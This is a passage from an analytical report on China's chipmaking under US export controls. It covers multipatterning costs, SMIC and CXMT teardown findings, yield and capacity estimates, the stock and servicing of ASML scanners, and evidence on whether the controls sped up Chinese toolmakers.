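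Another technique uses thin films to multiply the lines, so it needs no second exposure to place them:

1. The fab prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm and etches them into a temporary layer. These temporary lines are mandrels.
2. A deposition machine covers everything with a thin film of even thickness, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. An etching machine cuts straight down until the film survives only as a thin wall on each side of every mandrel. These walls are spacers.
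4. The fab removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so there are now twice as many lines, at a pitch of 40 nm.
5. The spacers serve as the mask for etching the layer below.

This is called self-aligned double patterning. If the fab repeats the process with the spacers as new mandrels, it gets quadruple patterning and a pitch of 20 nm. The thickness of the film, which fabs can control very precisely, sets the width of the lines.

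Spacers can only produce long, regular lines, though, and a circuit needs lines that start and stop. The fab has to cut the long lines with further exposures, and each cut must hit one line without damaging its neighbours, so alignment error becomes a problem again.

The extra steps also take time. Fedasiuk and Torres put a modern 7 nm chip at more than 80 lithography steps, and say that a dozen or so critical layers need two to four DUV exposures each. If 12 layers out of 80 need four exposures, the total becomes

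68 + 12 × 4 = 116,

or 45% more. The load on immersion machines grows faster than that, because they do the extra exposures while cheaper scanners can handle many of the easy layers. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC uses EUV hours. Spacers save some exposures but need more deposition and etching, which moves part of the burden to other machines.

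Finally, every step can ruin a die. Suppose each of the 36 extra exposures, with its etching and cleaning, spoils 1% of the dies. The share that survives is

0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.70,

so the fab loses 30% of its dies before counting any other defect.

### Where it stops paying

Resolution does not set the practical limit. An immersion machine can in theory print a pitch as small as about 72 nm in a single exposure, and quadruple patterning reduces that to 18 nm. That is much finer than the 32 nm pitch that Intel's newest process, 18A, supports in its lowest wiring layer.

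The main limit is cost, which rises in jumps. Double patterning works down to a pitch of about 36 nm, half the theoretical minimum for a single exposure. Layers with a smaller pitch need quadruple patterning, which adds another round of film deposition, etching and cuts. Each new generation of chips has more of these layers.

A company that can buy EUV machines can replace several of these steps with one EUV exposure. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV and started using it in the next version of the process. An industry official told The Korea Herald that "the economics simply don't work" if a fab needs multiple exposures to match one EUV exposure. Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association calls EUV effectively indispensable below 7 nm.

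SMIC has no such choice, and its customers cannot go elsewhere. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. If that premium applies to each wafer, and TSMC gets 80% of its dies to work, a good SMIC chip costs

1.45 × 80 / 20 = 5.8

times as much. No ordinary foundry could sell chips on those terms. A state that wants the chips for strategic reasons might still pay, at least for small volumes.

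### What SMIC and CXMT have made

SMIC sold its first 7 nm chips in 2022. It used an improved version of the process, N+2, to make Huawei's Kirin 9000s phone processor in 2023 and the two processors that followed. The newest version, N+3, appeared in the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on a teardown of that chip, describes N+3 as a scaled-down 7 nm process that remains well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

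The most detailed public teardown is *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Ahmad and Wagner cut through a Kirin 9030 Pro and compared it with a cheap MediaTek phone chip that TSMC makes on N6. In the table, fins are the thin upright walls of silicon that carry a transistor's current, and M0, M1 and M2 are the lowest layers of wiring.

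| Feature | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | SMIC's likely method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| M0 pitch | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| M1 pitch | 38 nm | 57 nm | Double patterning |
| M2 pitch | 40 nm | about 40 nm | Double patterning |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million | |

SMIC has therefore slightly passed the density of N6, a TSMC process that uses EUV. Some of the gain comes from layout. For example, SMIC saves space by placing the electrical contact directly on top of a transistor's gate, which TSMC does not do in N6. SMIC's M0 pitch is even finer than the 36 nm in Intel's latest PC processor, but Intel's process is far denser overall, and Ahmad and Wagner warn against concluding much from one layer.

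Density has not brought comparable performance. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's best core on integer work and draws 1 watt, against 4.5 for Huawei's. Apple therefore gets

1.2 × 4.5 = 5.4

times as much work from each watt. SMIC's process explains only part of this, since Apple also designs better cores.

SMIC uses the same immersion machines to make AI processors. The Economist reported in December 2026 that SMIC was pushing these machines to their limit to make chips such as Huawei's Ascend 950.

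The phones also show that Chinese memory has advanced without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner found DRAM from CXMT in some of the 16 GB models, in a package dated November 2025. The die size fits CXMT's G4 process, which stores about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, above the 0.288 at which US rules start to treat DRAM as advanced. Other units of the same phone use Samsung memory that is roughly one generation ahead of G4 and that Samsung has made in volume since 2022. CXMT is at least one generation behind in DRAM, a smaller gap than SMIC's in logic.

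### Whether SMIC can shrink further

David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told The Economist that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Ahmad and Wagner are less sure, and sketch a possible N+4 process with 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about as dense as TSMC's 5 nm. It would need an M2 pitch of about 35 nm, which is slightly too fine for double patterning, so M2 would need quadruple patterning. M1 probably would too, unless SMIC gave up some flexibility in its wiring.

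They consider each of these changes plausible but expect combining them to be harder than moving from N+2 to N+3. That move took about two years, so N+4 might arrive in 2028 or later, at least eight years after TSMC's 5 nm. A further process, N+5, could move the power wiring to the back of the wafer and reach 163.6 million, similar to one version of Intel's 18A. SMIC would then have to learn to thin wafers and align structures on both sides, and its chips would still cost much more than Intel's.

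Dai and the teardown disagree less than they seem to, because a process can be physically possible and still not be worth running. A phone or AI chip made on N+4 would show that Dai was wrong about the physics, but volume and price data would be needed to tell whether the method is still economical.

Huawei's plan relies increasingly on stacking. Its "LogicFolding" design splits a block of logic across dies bonded face to face, which shortens the wires between transistors. Huawei aims for 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, but this figure counts the transistors in every layer and the area of only one. Counting the same way, Ahmad and Wagner get 460 million for an AMD processor due in 2026. Stacking could make Huawei's chips faster without finer lithography, but it would also use more silicon per chip, and SMIC already cannot make enough.

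### Yield, and why smaller dies help

Industry insiders told The Economist that multipatterning gives a yield of about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. The lower yield alone doubles the cost of each good chip, and the extra steps add to it. Other estimates put SMIC's yield at 20% to 40% in early 2025 and a rumoured 30% in February 2026. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested, expects significant yield problems on SMIC's N+3 process.

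Chinese equipment seems to be another cause, besides multipatterning. Nikkei Asia reported in 2025 that both SMIC and CXMT had lost a significant share of their output because they were using it. Some of the gap between 40% and 80% may therefore close as that equipment improves, even if lithography stays the same.

Yield figures also mean little without the size of the die. A simple model assumes that defects fall at random and that one defect kills a die:

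Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A the area of the die in square centimetres and D the number of defects per square centimetre. For an AI die of 6 cm², a yield of 40% implies

D = −ln(0.40) / 6 ≈ 0.15,

and a yield of 80% implies about 0.04. On these numbers the Chinese fab has four times as many defects, though its yield is only half as high.

If the fab cuts the die to 3 cm² and the defect density stays at 0.15, the yield rises to

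exp(−3 × 0.153) ≈ 0.63.

A phone chip the size of the Kirin 9030, about 1.4 cm², would reach a yield of 81%. SMIC could therefore have a healthy phone business and a poor yield on AI processors with the same process, so a new Huawei phone is weak evidence of how well SMIC can make AI chips.

These figures are illustrative, not measurements of SMIC's fabs. Real defects tend to cluster, and a designer can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. But the model shows why Chinese companies want to join small dies in one package. A wafer with room for 60 large dies or 120 half-size ones would yield 24 good large dies or about 76 good halves. Joined in pairs, the halves make 38 processors, nearly 60% more from the same silicon.

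The whole gain comes from testing the halves before joining them. If the factory paired them blindly, both would work in only

0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40

of the packages, which is no better than the large die. Joining them also has its own failures. If it spoils one package in ten, the 38 processors become 34. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise suggests that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese AI chip companies reasonable yields and large volumes. The price is that signals have to travel between the dies, which takes more time and power than moving them within one.

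### How many advanced wafers SMIC makes

SemiAnalysis projected in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year and 80,000 by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*. That projection implies about 60,000 a month in 2026.

The available evidence suggests SMIC fell well short. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (February 2026) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that put China's total at about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm. Nikkei's sources said China aimed for 100,000 within one or two years and 500,000 by 2030.

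SMIC's own expansion plan offers a rough check. The company expected to add capacity for about 40,000 large wafers a month in 2026, across old and new processes, according to MForum.ru's *SMIC продолжит наращивать мощности по производству полупроводников на кремниевых пластинах* (2026). If every one of them went to 7 nm, the total would just reach

20,000 + 40,000 = 60,000.

That is very unlikely, because SMIC is also expanding to meet demand for older kinds of chips. The projection is still possible, since SMIC could also convert some 14 nm lines and the two estimates may define capacity differently. But a figure between 20,000 and 60,000 by the end of 2026 seems much more likely.

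Customers behave as if manufacturing capacity is scarce. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chip companies than their ability to design chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and said it could not fully meet demand. But that figure covers all its processes, and SMIC attributed most of the surge to chips such as power controllers.

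In August 2026 SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class logic chips. That may change, because Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. A second producer would add capacity and make controls aimed at SMIC alone less effective.

### The machines China owns

The fullest count of China's immersion machines comes from the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank that wants to ban their sale to China. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports that CTS counted 343 machines imported from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. The Economist's figure of at least 340 probably comes from the same count, since the number more than doubles after 2023 in both.

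Lower counts mostly describe a part of this stock:

| What the count includes | Machines |
|---|---|
| All immersion machines imported by Chinese-owned fabs | 343 |
| Those suited to 7 nm work | about 298 |
| NXT:1980i models only | about 270 |
| Newer models, which ASML no longer expects to sell to China | 28 |
| Older models | about 45 |
| Bought in 2024 alone | about 90 |

CTS's count of 343 machines leaves out foreign-owned fabs in China and does not subtract machines that fabs had retired or re-exported, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*.

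The yearly figures are estimates too. ASML does not publish them, and Tom's Hardware notes that nobody can reconstruct them from ASML's accounts. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024, so the estimate of 90 for China implies a 70% share. Fedasiuk and Torres also arrive at about 90, but they assume that 70% share, so their figure is not an independent check. China's unusually large share of ASML's total sales in those years makes the estimate plausible.

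About 300 suitable machines is a lot compared with SMIC's output. A machine that exposed 275 wafers an hour without ever stopping would make 2.4 million exposures a year. At 116 exposures per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would take

20,000 × 12 × 116 / 2,400,000 ≈ 12 machines.

Machines can't run nonstop, and at half the nonstop rate SMIC would need about 23 immersion machines. Even this overestimates the number needed, because it assumes that immersion machines do every exposure.

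Chinese fabs use most of their immersion lithography machines to make memory and 28 nm chips, of which China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply. Advanced fabs also lack other equipment. Nick Brown, who co-wrote the CTS study, says in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that etching and deposition tools are also a constraint, but he expects China to replace those before it can replace lithography machines. If he is right, China could make many more 7 nm chips with its existing lithography machines once it has the other tools.

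Brown estimates that with its current lithography machines, China could make only about a tenth as many AI chips as the United States through 2035, even if it used the machines for nothing else. China could make more if it keeps importing 90 machines a year, so Brown is more concerned about future sales than about the machines China already has.

### What would happen if servicing stopped

Fedasiuk and Torres say immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. They argue that China's fleet could run indefinitely without limits on servicing. The MATCH Act would restrict this maintenance.

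An unserviced machine would probably perform worse before it stopped working, because its lasers and moving parts wear and its alignment drifts. A 28 nm chip tolerates more wear and drift than a 7 nm chip, because fewer of its layers need several exposures to line up. The most advanced production would therefore suffer first, though a fab could use its best machines for that production and the worn ones for simpler work.

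Suppose China starts with 298 suitable lithography machines and takes apart the ones that fail for spare parts. How long the fleet would last depends on the failure rate, which nobody has had reason to measure.

| Machines lost each year | Left after five years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 176 |
| 20% | 98 |
| 50% | 9 |

If China lost 20% of its machines a year, it would still have enough after five years for today's 7 nm output, provided the remaining machines were accurate enough. It would not have enough for the 100,000 wafers a month that Nikkei's sources described, which would require about 116 machines running at the same half speed. If McGuire is right that China probably could not keep its scanners running, the outcome would be closer to the bottom row of the table.

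American toolmakers have been unable to service their machines in advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022, and SMIC still introduced its N+2 and N+3 processes. ASML has faced a partial limit. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said in April 2024 that at a small number of Chinese plants the company could do repairs but could not use spare parts under US export control, according to Asia Financial's *ASML Will Not Service Some China Equipment, Outgoing CEO Hints*. Both cases are only partial evidence of how Chinese fabs would manage without ASML's servicing, because its engineers never left.

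Chinese fabs have also begun to maintain their own lithography machines. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that they are upgrading older ASML scanners with reverse-engineered and grey-market parts. These upgrades show skill, but replacing a subsystem is easier than keeping hundreds of machines aligned to within a few nanometres for years.

Critics of a servicing ban worry about who would service the machines instead. A lithography veteran using the pseudonym Lithos Graphein told The Economist that Aishengna, which makes China's own immersion scanners, would probably take over servicing. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study the data stored in them.

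Access to the hardware would add little, since Chinese companies own hundreds of immersion scanners and can dismantle one at any time. TrendForce relays an unconfirmed report that a Chinese attempt to take apart an ASML machine damaged it. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that engineers could learn about the parts and some design choices of a captured EUV machine, but not how to integrate the whole system, manage its suppliers or maintain it. Much the same should be true of immersion machines.

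The staff and the data are a more serious concern because they could supply some of that missing knowledge. ASML's local engineers know how the machines fail and how to realign them, and Aishengna would learn from years of production data how a good scanner behaves in a working fab. Like a sales ban, a servicing ban would therefore mean fewer advanced chips at first but a competitive Chinese scanner sooner. Which effect matters more depends on how fast the machines degrade and how many of ASML's people Aishengna hires.

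## Whether China is replacing the other tools, and whether the controls are the cause

Chinese toolmakers have gained ground much faster in most other kinds of chipmaking equipment than in lithography. In 2025 they supplied roughly a quarter to a third of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought, up from less than a tenth in 2021. The controls helped them by forcing Chinese fabs to try their machines. But the controls also took away foreign parts and expertise, so it is much less clear that the controls will enable China to equip an advanced fab by itself any sooner.

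### How much of its equipment China makes

The China Semiconductor Industry Association put the domestic share of China's chipmaking equipment at 35% in 2025, up from 25% in 2024, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). The share was over 40% in etching and deposition, 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography. Most of the Chinese lithography machines are for older chips or packaging.

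Other estimates are lower. The broker Bernstein puts the share at under a tenth in 2021 and just over a quarter in 2026, according to an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times. The research firm Yole puts it at 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, and expects it to reach 39% by 2030 (Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*).

Timing probably explains much of the gap. Lin, who covers Chinese chip equipment for Bernstein, points out that Chinese toolmakers take almost a year to turn an order into revenue, while foreign ones take one or two quarters. When Chinese orders are growing fast, a count of revenue therefore lags behind a count of orders. Lin expected Chinese toolmakers' revenue to grow by 36% in 2026, to $15 billion, largely from orders they took in 2025. Their 2025 revenue would then be

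15 / 1.36 ≈ $11 billion,

or 24% of the $46.7 billion market in Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*. If we count the $15 billion in orders against the same market, the share becomes

15 / 46.7 ≈ 32%,

which is close to the association's figure. The association may also be using a wider market. Deloitte China applies the same 35% to a market of $55.9 billion, according to Financial News (2026). That would mean nearly $20 billion of Chinese equipment, more than Lin expected even for 2026. A total that large may include machines for testing and packaging chips, which are generally easier to make.

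The 35% exceeded a government target of 30% for 2025, according to news reports, but it does not show whether China met the harder 30% target in the 2015 roadmap that CSIS quotes. That target was for equipment used in 20 to 14 nm processes, while the 35% is an average over all equipment, much of it for older chips.

The biggest winner is Naura, a Beijing company that makes furnaces and machines for etching, deposition and cleaning. It took in $3.9 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, about six times its 2020 pace. The Japanese research firm Global Net ranked it fifth among the world's toolmakers in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026). It was eighth in 2022, when it was the only Chinese company in the top 20 (Financial News, 2026). Naura's growth is clear, but its exact rank is doubtful because it is placed ahead of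 KLA, whose revenue of about $12 billion in its 2025 financial year was more than twice as large. Global Net presumably leaves out part of KLA's business.

### Tool by tool

The table covers the main steps outside lithography. Its shares come from the association, analysts quoted by Reuters, and the Chinese data firm Ijiwei, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs*. The photoresist figure is from the AI Futures Project. An empty cell means none of the sources cited here or below gives a figure.

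| Step | Main Chinese suppliers | Chinese share in China | Most advanced reported use in China | Still mostly imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Naura, AMEC | Over 40%; 50–60% at older nodes | 14 nm in production, 7 nm in tests | The most demanding machines |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | Over 40%, or 20–30% | Flash memory at YMTC | Atomic layer deposition |
| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | About 50%, including resist stripping | 28 nm at Hua Hong | |
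| Resist stripping | Naura, Mattson | Over 80% | | |
| Measurement and inspection | Skyverse, Jingce | 25% | | High-end machines |
| Photoresist for DUV | | Under 1% | | Nearly all of it |
| Design software | Empyrean | | | |

Etching is the most impressive of these. Naura's machines work in production at 14 nm, and SMIC is testing them on a 7 nm line, according to Reuters' sources. AMEC (Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment), its smaller rival, said it had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by June 2026 (China Daily, *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment*, 2026). AMEC also says TSMC's supply chain uses its etching technology down to 3 nm. TSMC has not confirmed this, and TrendForce reports only that a 5 nm machine had entered validation there. Chinese fabs still import some of the machines that are hardest to make.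 One kind etches at very low temperatures, and in April 2026 a House committee removed a ban on it from the MATCH Act. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron would have lost sales under the ban.

Deposition covers several technologies, and China's position in them varies widely. Piotech's share of one type of machine on YMTC's flash-memory lines rose from 15% to 30%. Naura went from 1% to 10% of the world market for another type between 2019 and 2024, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But Chinese companies had less than 1% of the world market for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. Advanced chips need this precision, for instance in the even films that become spacers in multipatterning. A fab that tried to run SMIC's 7 nm process entirely on Chinese machines would probably struggle with atomic layer deposition even if it had a good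 Chinese scanner.

China's highest shares are in easier and smaller markets. Resist stripping, which removes leftover photoresist after etching, was worth about $300 million worldwide in 2024, against $18.5 billion for dry etching. Much of China's position in resist stripping comes from Mattson, a US-based company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016. In polishing, Hwatsing raised China's share of the world market from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, and SMIC, YMTC and CXMT all use its machines.

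Measurement is a more serious gap, although the Chinese share has risen by about ten percentage points since 2022. A fab with poor inspection machines finds it harder to work out why its chips fail. Yole lists high-end measurement tools among the machines that China still imports, along with tools for lithography and for ion implantation, the step that fires atoms into the silicon.

Materials get less attention than machines but are just as necessary. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresists that DUV machines use, and have barely begun research on resists for EUV. A Chinese-made scanner would therefore still need Japanese photoresists. Chinese industry leaders also name silicon wafers as a weak point.

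China has more than 100 developers of chip design software. The head of Empyrean, the leading one, co-signed an article that lists design software as a chokepoint, which suggests that even Empyrean does not think it has caught up.

### Buying Chinese by order

China has not published its rule that Chinese suppliers must provide at least half of the equipment for new capacity. Reuters learned of it from three people, who said that applicants must prove compliance through their procurement tenders and that officials usually reject those who fall short. Officials relax the rule for advanced lines, where Chinese machines are not always available. The rule therefore has the most effect at older nodes, where fabs could still buy foreign machines.

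Half is a demanding target for a fab that has to import its lithography machines. If those take a quarter of the equipment budget, as they do on average worldwide, Chinese suppliers must provide

50 / 75 ≈ 67%

of everything else.

YMTC's third fab in Wuhan, due to start up in late 2026, is the first leading-edge memory plant to meet Beijing's 50% threshold for local tooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*. Flash memory suits the rule unusually well because YMTC increases capacity by stacking more layers of memory cells, so it can keep the same lithography machines from one generation to the next. The hard part is etching deep, narrow holes through the whole stack, and Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching. A fab making 7 nm processors cannot avoid lithography in this way, so YMTC's success is weak evidence of how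 soon SMIC could do the same.

Chinese machines have also reduced the performance of YMTC's chips somewhat. In 2024 TechInsights found that a new YMTC chip had 70 fewer layers than its 232-layer predecessor, because the company's yield had dropped with Chinese tools (Taipei Times (2024)). By late 2025 Naura was supplying etching machines for chips with more than 300 layers. That is fast progress, but YMTC will build two more fabs only if the yield at its third fab is high enough.

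Chinese industry leaders called the country's chip industry "small, fragmented and weak" in a journal article that drew wide attention in March 2026, according to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026). The group includes SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of YMTC, Naura and Empyrean, as heise online's *Lithography systems* reports. They count more than 180 companies in wafer-fab equipment alone and want a national effort to pool money and people by 2030.

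Naura and Empyrean would probably gain from such a consolidation, so their leaders have a reason to make the industry's situation sound bad. But toolmakers' financial results support what they say. ACM Research's gross margin fell from 50.1% to 44.4% in 2025 and AMEC's slipped to 39.2%, even though both had record sales. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, mainly blames a price war among Chinese suppliers. Lower prices help fabs but leave toolmakers with less to spend on research.

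### Whether the controls raised China's effort

Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers lacked willing customers at least as much as they lacked money. CSIS estimates that they then held 10 to 15% of the home market, and attributes the low share to weak demand from Chinese fabs. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the 2023 restrictions left it no choice.

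The fabs had good reasons for their reluctance. A new etching or deposition machine typically needs 18 to 24 months of testing before a leading fab can rely on it, and a bad machine ruins wafers that the fab could have sold. The fabs were still reluctant in May 2026, when SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, and AMEC's chief executive, Gerald Yin, went on state television to ask them to try more Chinese machines, starting with batches of up to 100 wafers.

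The order in which fabs switched to Chinese tools also suggests that the controls caused the shift. Lin (2026) writes that before 2025 the Chinese share rose mainly in advanced logic and flash memory, where the need was most urgent. Makers of older logic chips began switching in 2026 as Chinese machines improved, and Lin expects DRAM makers to start in 2027. SMIC and YMTC were on the Entity List by the end of 2022, so the companies that the controls hit hardest were among the first to change suppliers.

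The main objection is that China was trying to replace foreign machines long before anyone restricted them. A state research programme backed lithography from 2002. The science plan of 2006 led to a national project for chipmaking equipment in 2008. The first national chip fund followed in 2014 with 139 billion yuan, and invested in AMEC a year later. In 2015 the "Made in China 2025" roadmap set targets for Chinese equipment at each group of nodes, including immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

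These programmes show that Beijing already wanted to replace foreign tools before the controls. The controls may still have contributed, because after nearly two decades of state support Chinese toolmakers had only about a tenth of their home market. State money helped to build machines, but fabs could still decline to use them.

The effect also began before the strictest rules. In 2019, after Washington had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, YMTC put more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work on removing American technology from its supply chain. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time. Fear of future controls was enough to prompt this work, so comparing the years before and after October 2022 probably understates the effect of American policy.

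The state also kept raising its spending. The second chip fund, in 2019, was 204 billion yuan and the third, in 2024, was 344 billion, according to ITIF. TrendForce cites a report that Beijing was preparing up to 500 billion yuan more in subsidies. Some of this growth would surely have happened without the controls.

Part of the latest jump in market share may be simple arithmetic. Chinese fabs stockpiled foreign machines in 2024 and bought less in 2025. If foreign sales fell by 10% and Chinese sales did not change, a Chinese share of 25% would rise to

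25 / (25 + 67.5) ≈ 27%.

That would account for two of the ten percentage points by which the association's figure rose.

### What firm-level studies found

The best evidence on cause comes from an older and broader rule, a 2007 US restriction on exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 before it took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only goods in the dropped categories.

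The restricted group's imports of these goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and its total imports of them fell by 55.4%, so other countries made up only part of the loss. Compared with the other group, its research spending rose by 49.1% and its patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before.

This is strong but imperfect evidence that controls can raise effort. Officials kept the products with the clearest military value, and Beijing may have chosen to support the same products under its 2006 plan, in which case Chinese policy would have caused some of the increase. That is less likely because the response came mainly from companies the state did not own. A bigger limitation is that patents and research budgets do not show whether anyone ended up with a product as good as the one they had lost.

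*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers more recent controls and both sides of the trade. It matches 92 Chinese companies on US restriction lists with their American suppliers, then compares those suppliers with similar American exporters over the three years before and after a listing.

The listed Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, but that count does not measure how good the new suppliers are. The companies also bought more from existing suppliers in other countries. This fits the history of chipmaking tools, where ASML and Tokyo Electron gained sales that American companies had lost.

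Patent evidence gives less support to the idea that controls spur innovation. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technology fields that Washington restricted with fields it did not. American applicants filed 12 to 40% fewer patents in China in the restricted fields, and Chinese companies filed fewer abroad. The paper suggests that Chinese companies that had been aiming at the American market lost some of their reason to innovate.

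### Whether American toolmakers lost the money for research

People who argue that controls backfire also say that they deprive American toolmakers of research money. Crosignani and colleagues found that the revenue of affected American suppliers fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, and that they did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years. Their shares fell by 2.5% on average after a listing, a total loss of $130 billion in market value. Their capital investment did not fall significantly, and the study did not measure research spending.

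CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries since 2017 and found no substantial evidence that the controls had reduced their research spending or patenting.

The two findings are compatible, because the New York Fed study covers many industries and toolmakers have done better than most. On Yole's figures, China's equipment market grew from $30.0 billion in 2021 to $46.7 billion in 2025, so foreign toolmakers' sales there rose from about $27.6 billion to $35.9 billion even as their share fell. American toolmakers now ship most of their Chinese orders from other countries. Their shipments from the United States fell by 34%, to about $2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*.

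The claim about research budgets has therefore not come true so far, but it still could if the Chinese market shrinks. Chinese fabs may not keep buying at the pace of recent years, and if DRAM makers drop their American suppliers in 2027, as Lin expects, those suppliers could lose sales as well as market share.

### Whether the controls brought success closer

Extra effort does not necessarily bring earlier success, because the speed of a company's progress depends on how much it gets for its money as well as how much it spends. People on both sides often equate extra effort with earlier success.

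Suppose a Chinese toolmaker is ten years from matching a foreign machine. If controls raise its research by 49%, as Liu and colleagues found after the 2007 rule, and progress rises in proportion, it needs

10 / 1.49 ≈ 6.7 years.

But suppose the controls also cut it off from foreign parts and advisers, so that each yuan of research achieves a third less. The time becomes

10 / (1.49 × 0.67) ≈ 10 years,

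and all the extra effort has only made up for the lost help.

Chinese toolmakers and fabs did lose foreign help. Until October 2022, the toolmakers could generally buy American components and hire American consultants, and foreign suppliers sometimes helped the fabs develop advanced processes. CSIS found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. One explanation it offers is that the early controls of 2018 to 2020 frightened China into trying harder without cutting off much help, while those of 2022 and 2023 cut off help when effort was already near its maximum. Another is that fabs were stockpiling foreign machines, which left less demand for Chinese ones. The figures leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which may be among the biggest spenders.

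However, the controls gave Chinese toolmakers time to run their tools in working fabs, which state money alone had not secured. They also gave Chinese engineers new problems to learn from. When Lam Research could no longer service its machines in some Chinese fabs, Naura developed replacements for a worn part that holds the wafer in place.

If the controls had greatly sped up China's progress, it might have beaten the targets it set in 2015, before any of the controls. It wanted Chinese machines to make up half of its 90 nm lithography by 2020, but fell far short. It also wanted to produce immersion machines before 2025, but low-volume production began only in 2026. By this rough measure, there is no sign that China is ahead of schedule. But government targets are often too optimistic, so missing them does not prove that the controls slowed China down.

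Nobody can say with confidence what would have happened without the controls. Chinese toolmakers took about two decades to reach 8% of their home market, and at that average pace they would have needed almost four more decades to reach 23%. But fast-growing industries often look stagnant for years first, and research spending was already rising steeply after 2015.

Whether the controls sped up China's replacement of foreign tools probably depends on the tool. For etching, cleaning and the simpler kinds of deposition, Chinese companies had usable machines but lacked customers, so the controls probably brought wide adoption forward, perhaps by several years. For atomic layer deposition and high-end measurement, the obstacle is know-how, and losing foreign help may have hurt Chinese companies as much as gaining customers helped them. Because an advanced fab needs both groups of tools, the controls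 could have sped up most of China's tool industry without bringing an all-Chinese 7 nm line any closer.

Even if past controls spurred China's effort to replace foreign tools, new ones may add less to it. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that Beijing already expects Washington to cut it off at any time and will keep funding its chip industry whether or not the rules tighten. This argument is more convincing about the government than about the fabs. If DRAM makers or older logic fabs still buy foreign machines by choice, a wider ban would force them to switch and give Chinese toolmakers new customers.

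## How many AI chips China can make, and what the shortfall changes

Better chipmaking tools alone would not give Huawei many more AI processors in 2026, because it would not have enough memory for them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI processors that year, with a combined computing power less than 4% that of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, so including the other Chinese designers would bring China's total to about 5% of Nvidia's.

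### The scarcer part sets the output

An AI processor needs logic dies, which do the computing, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A factory that runs out of either has to stop, however much it has of the other:

finished processors = the smaller of (good dies / dies per processor) and (HBM stacks / stacks per processor).

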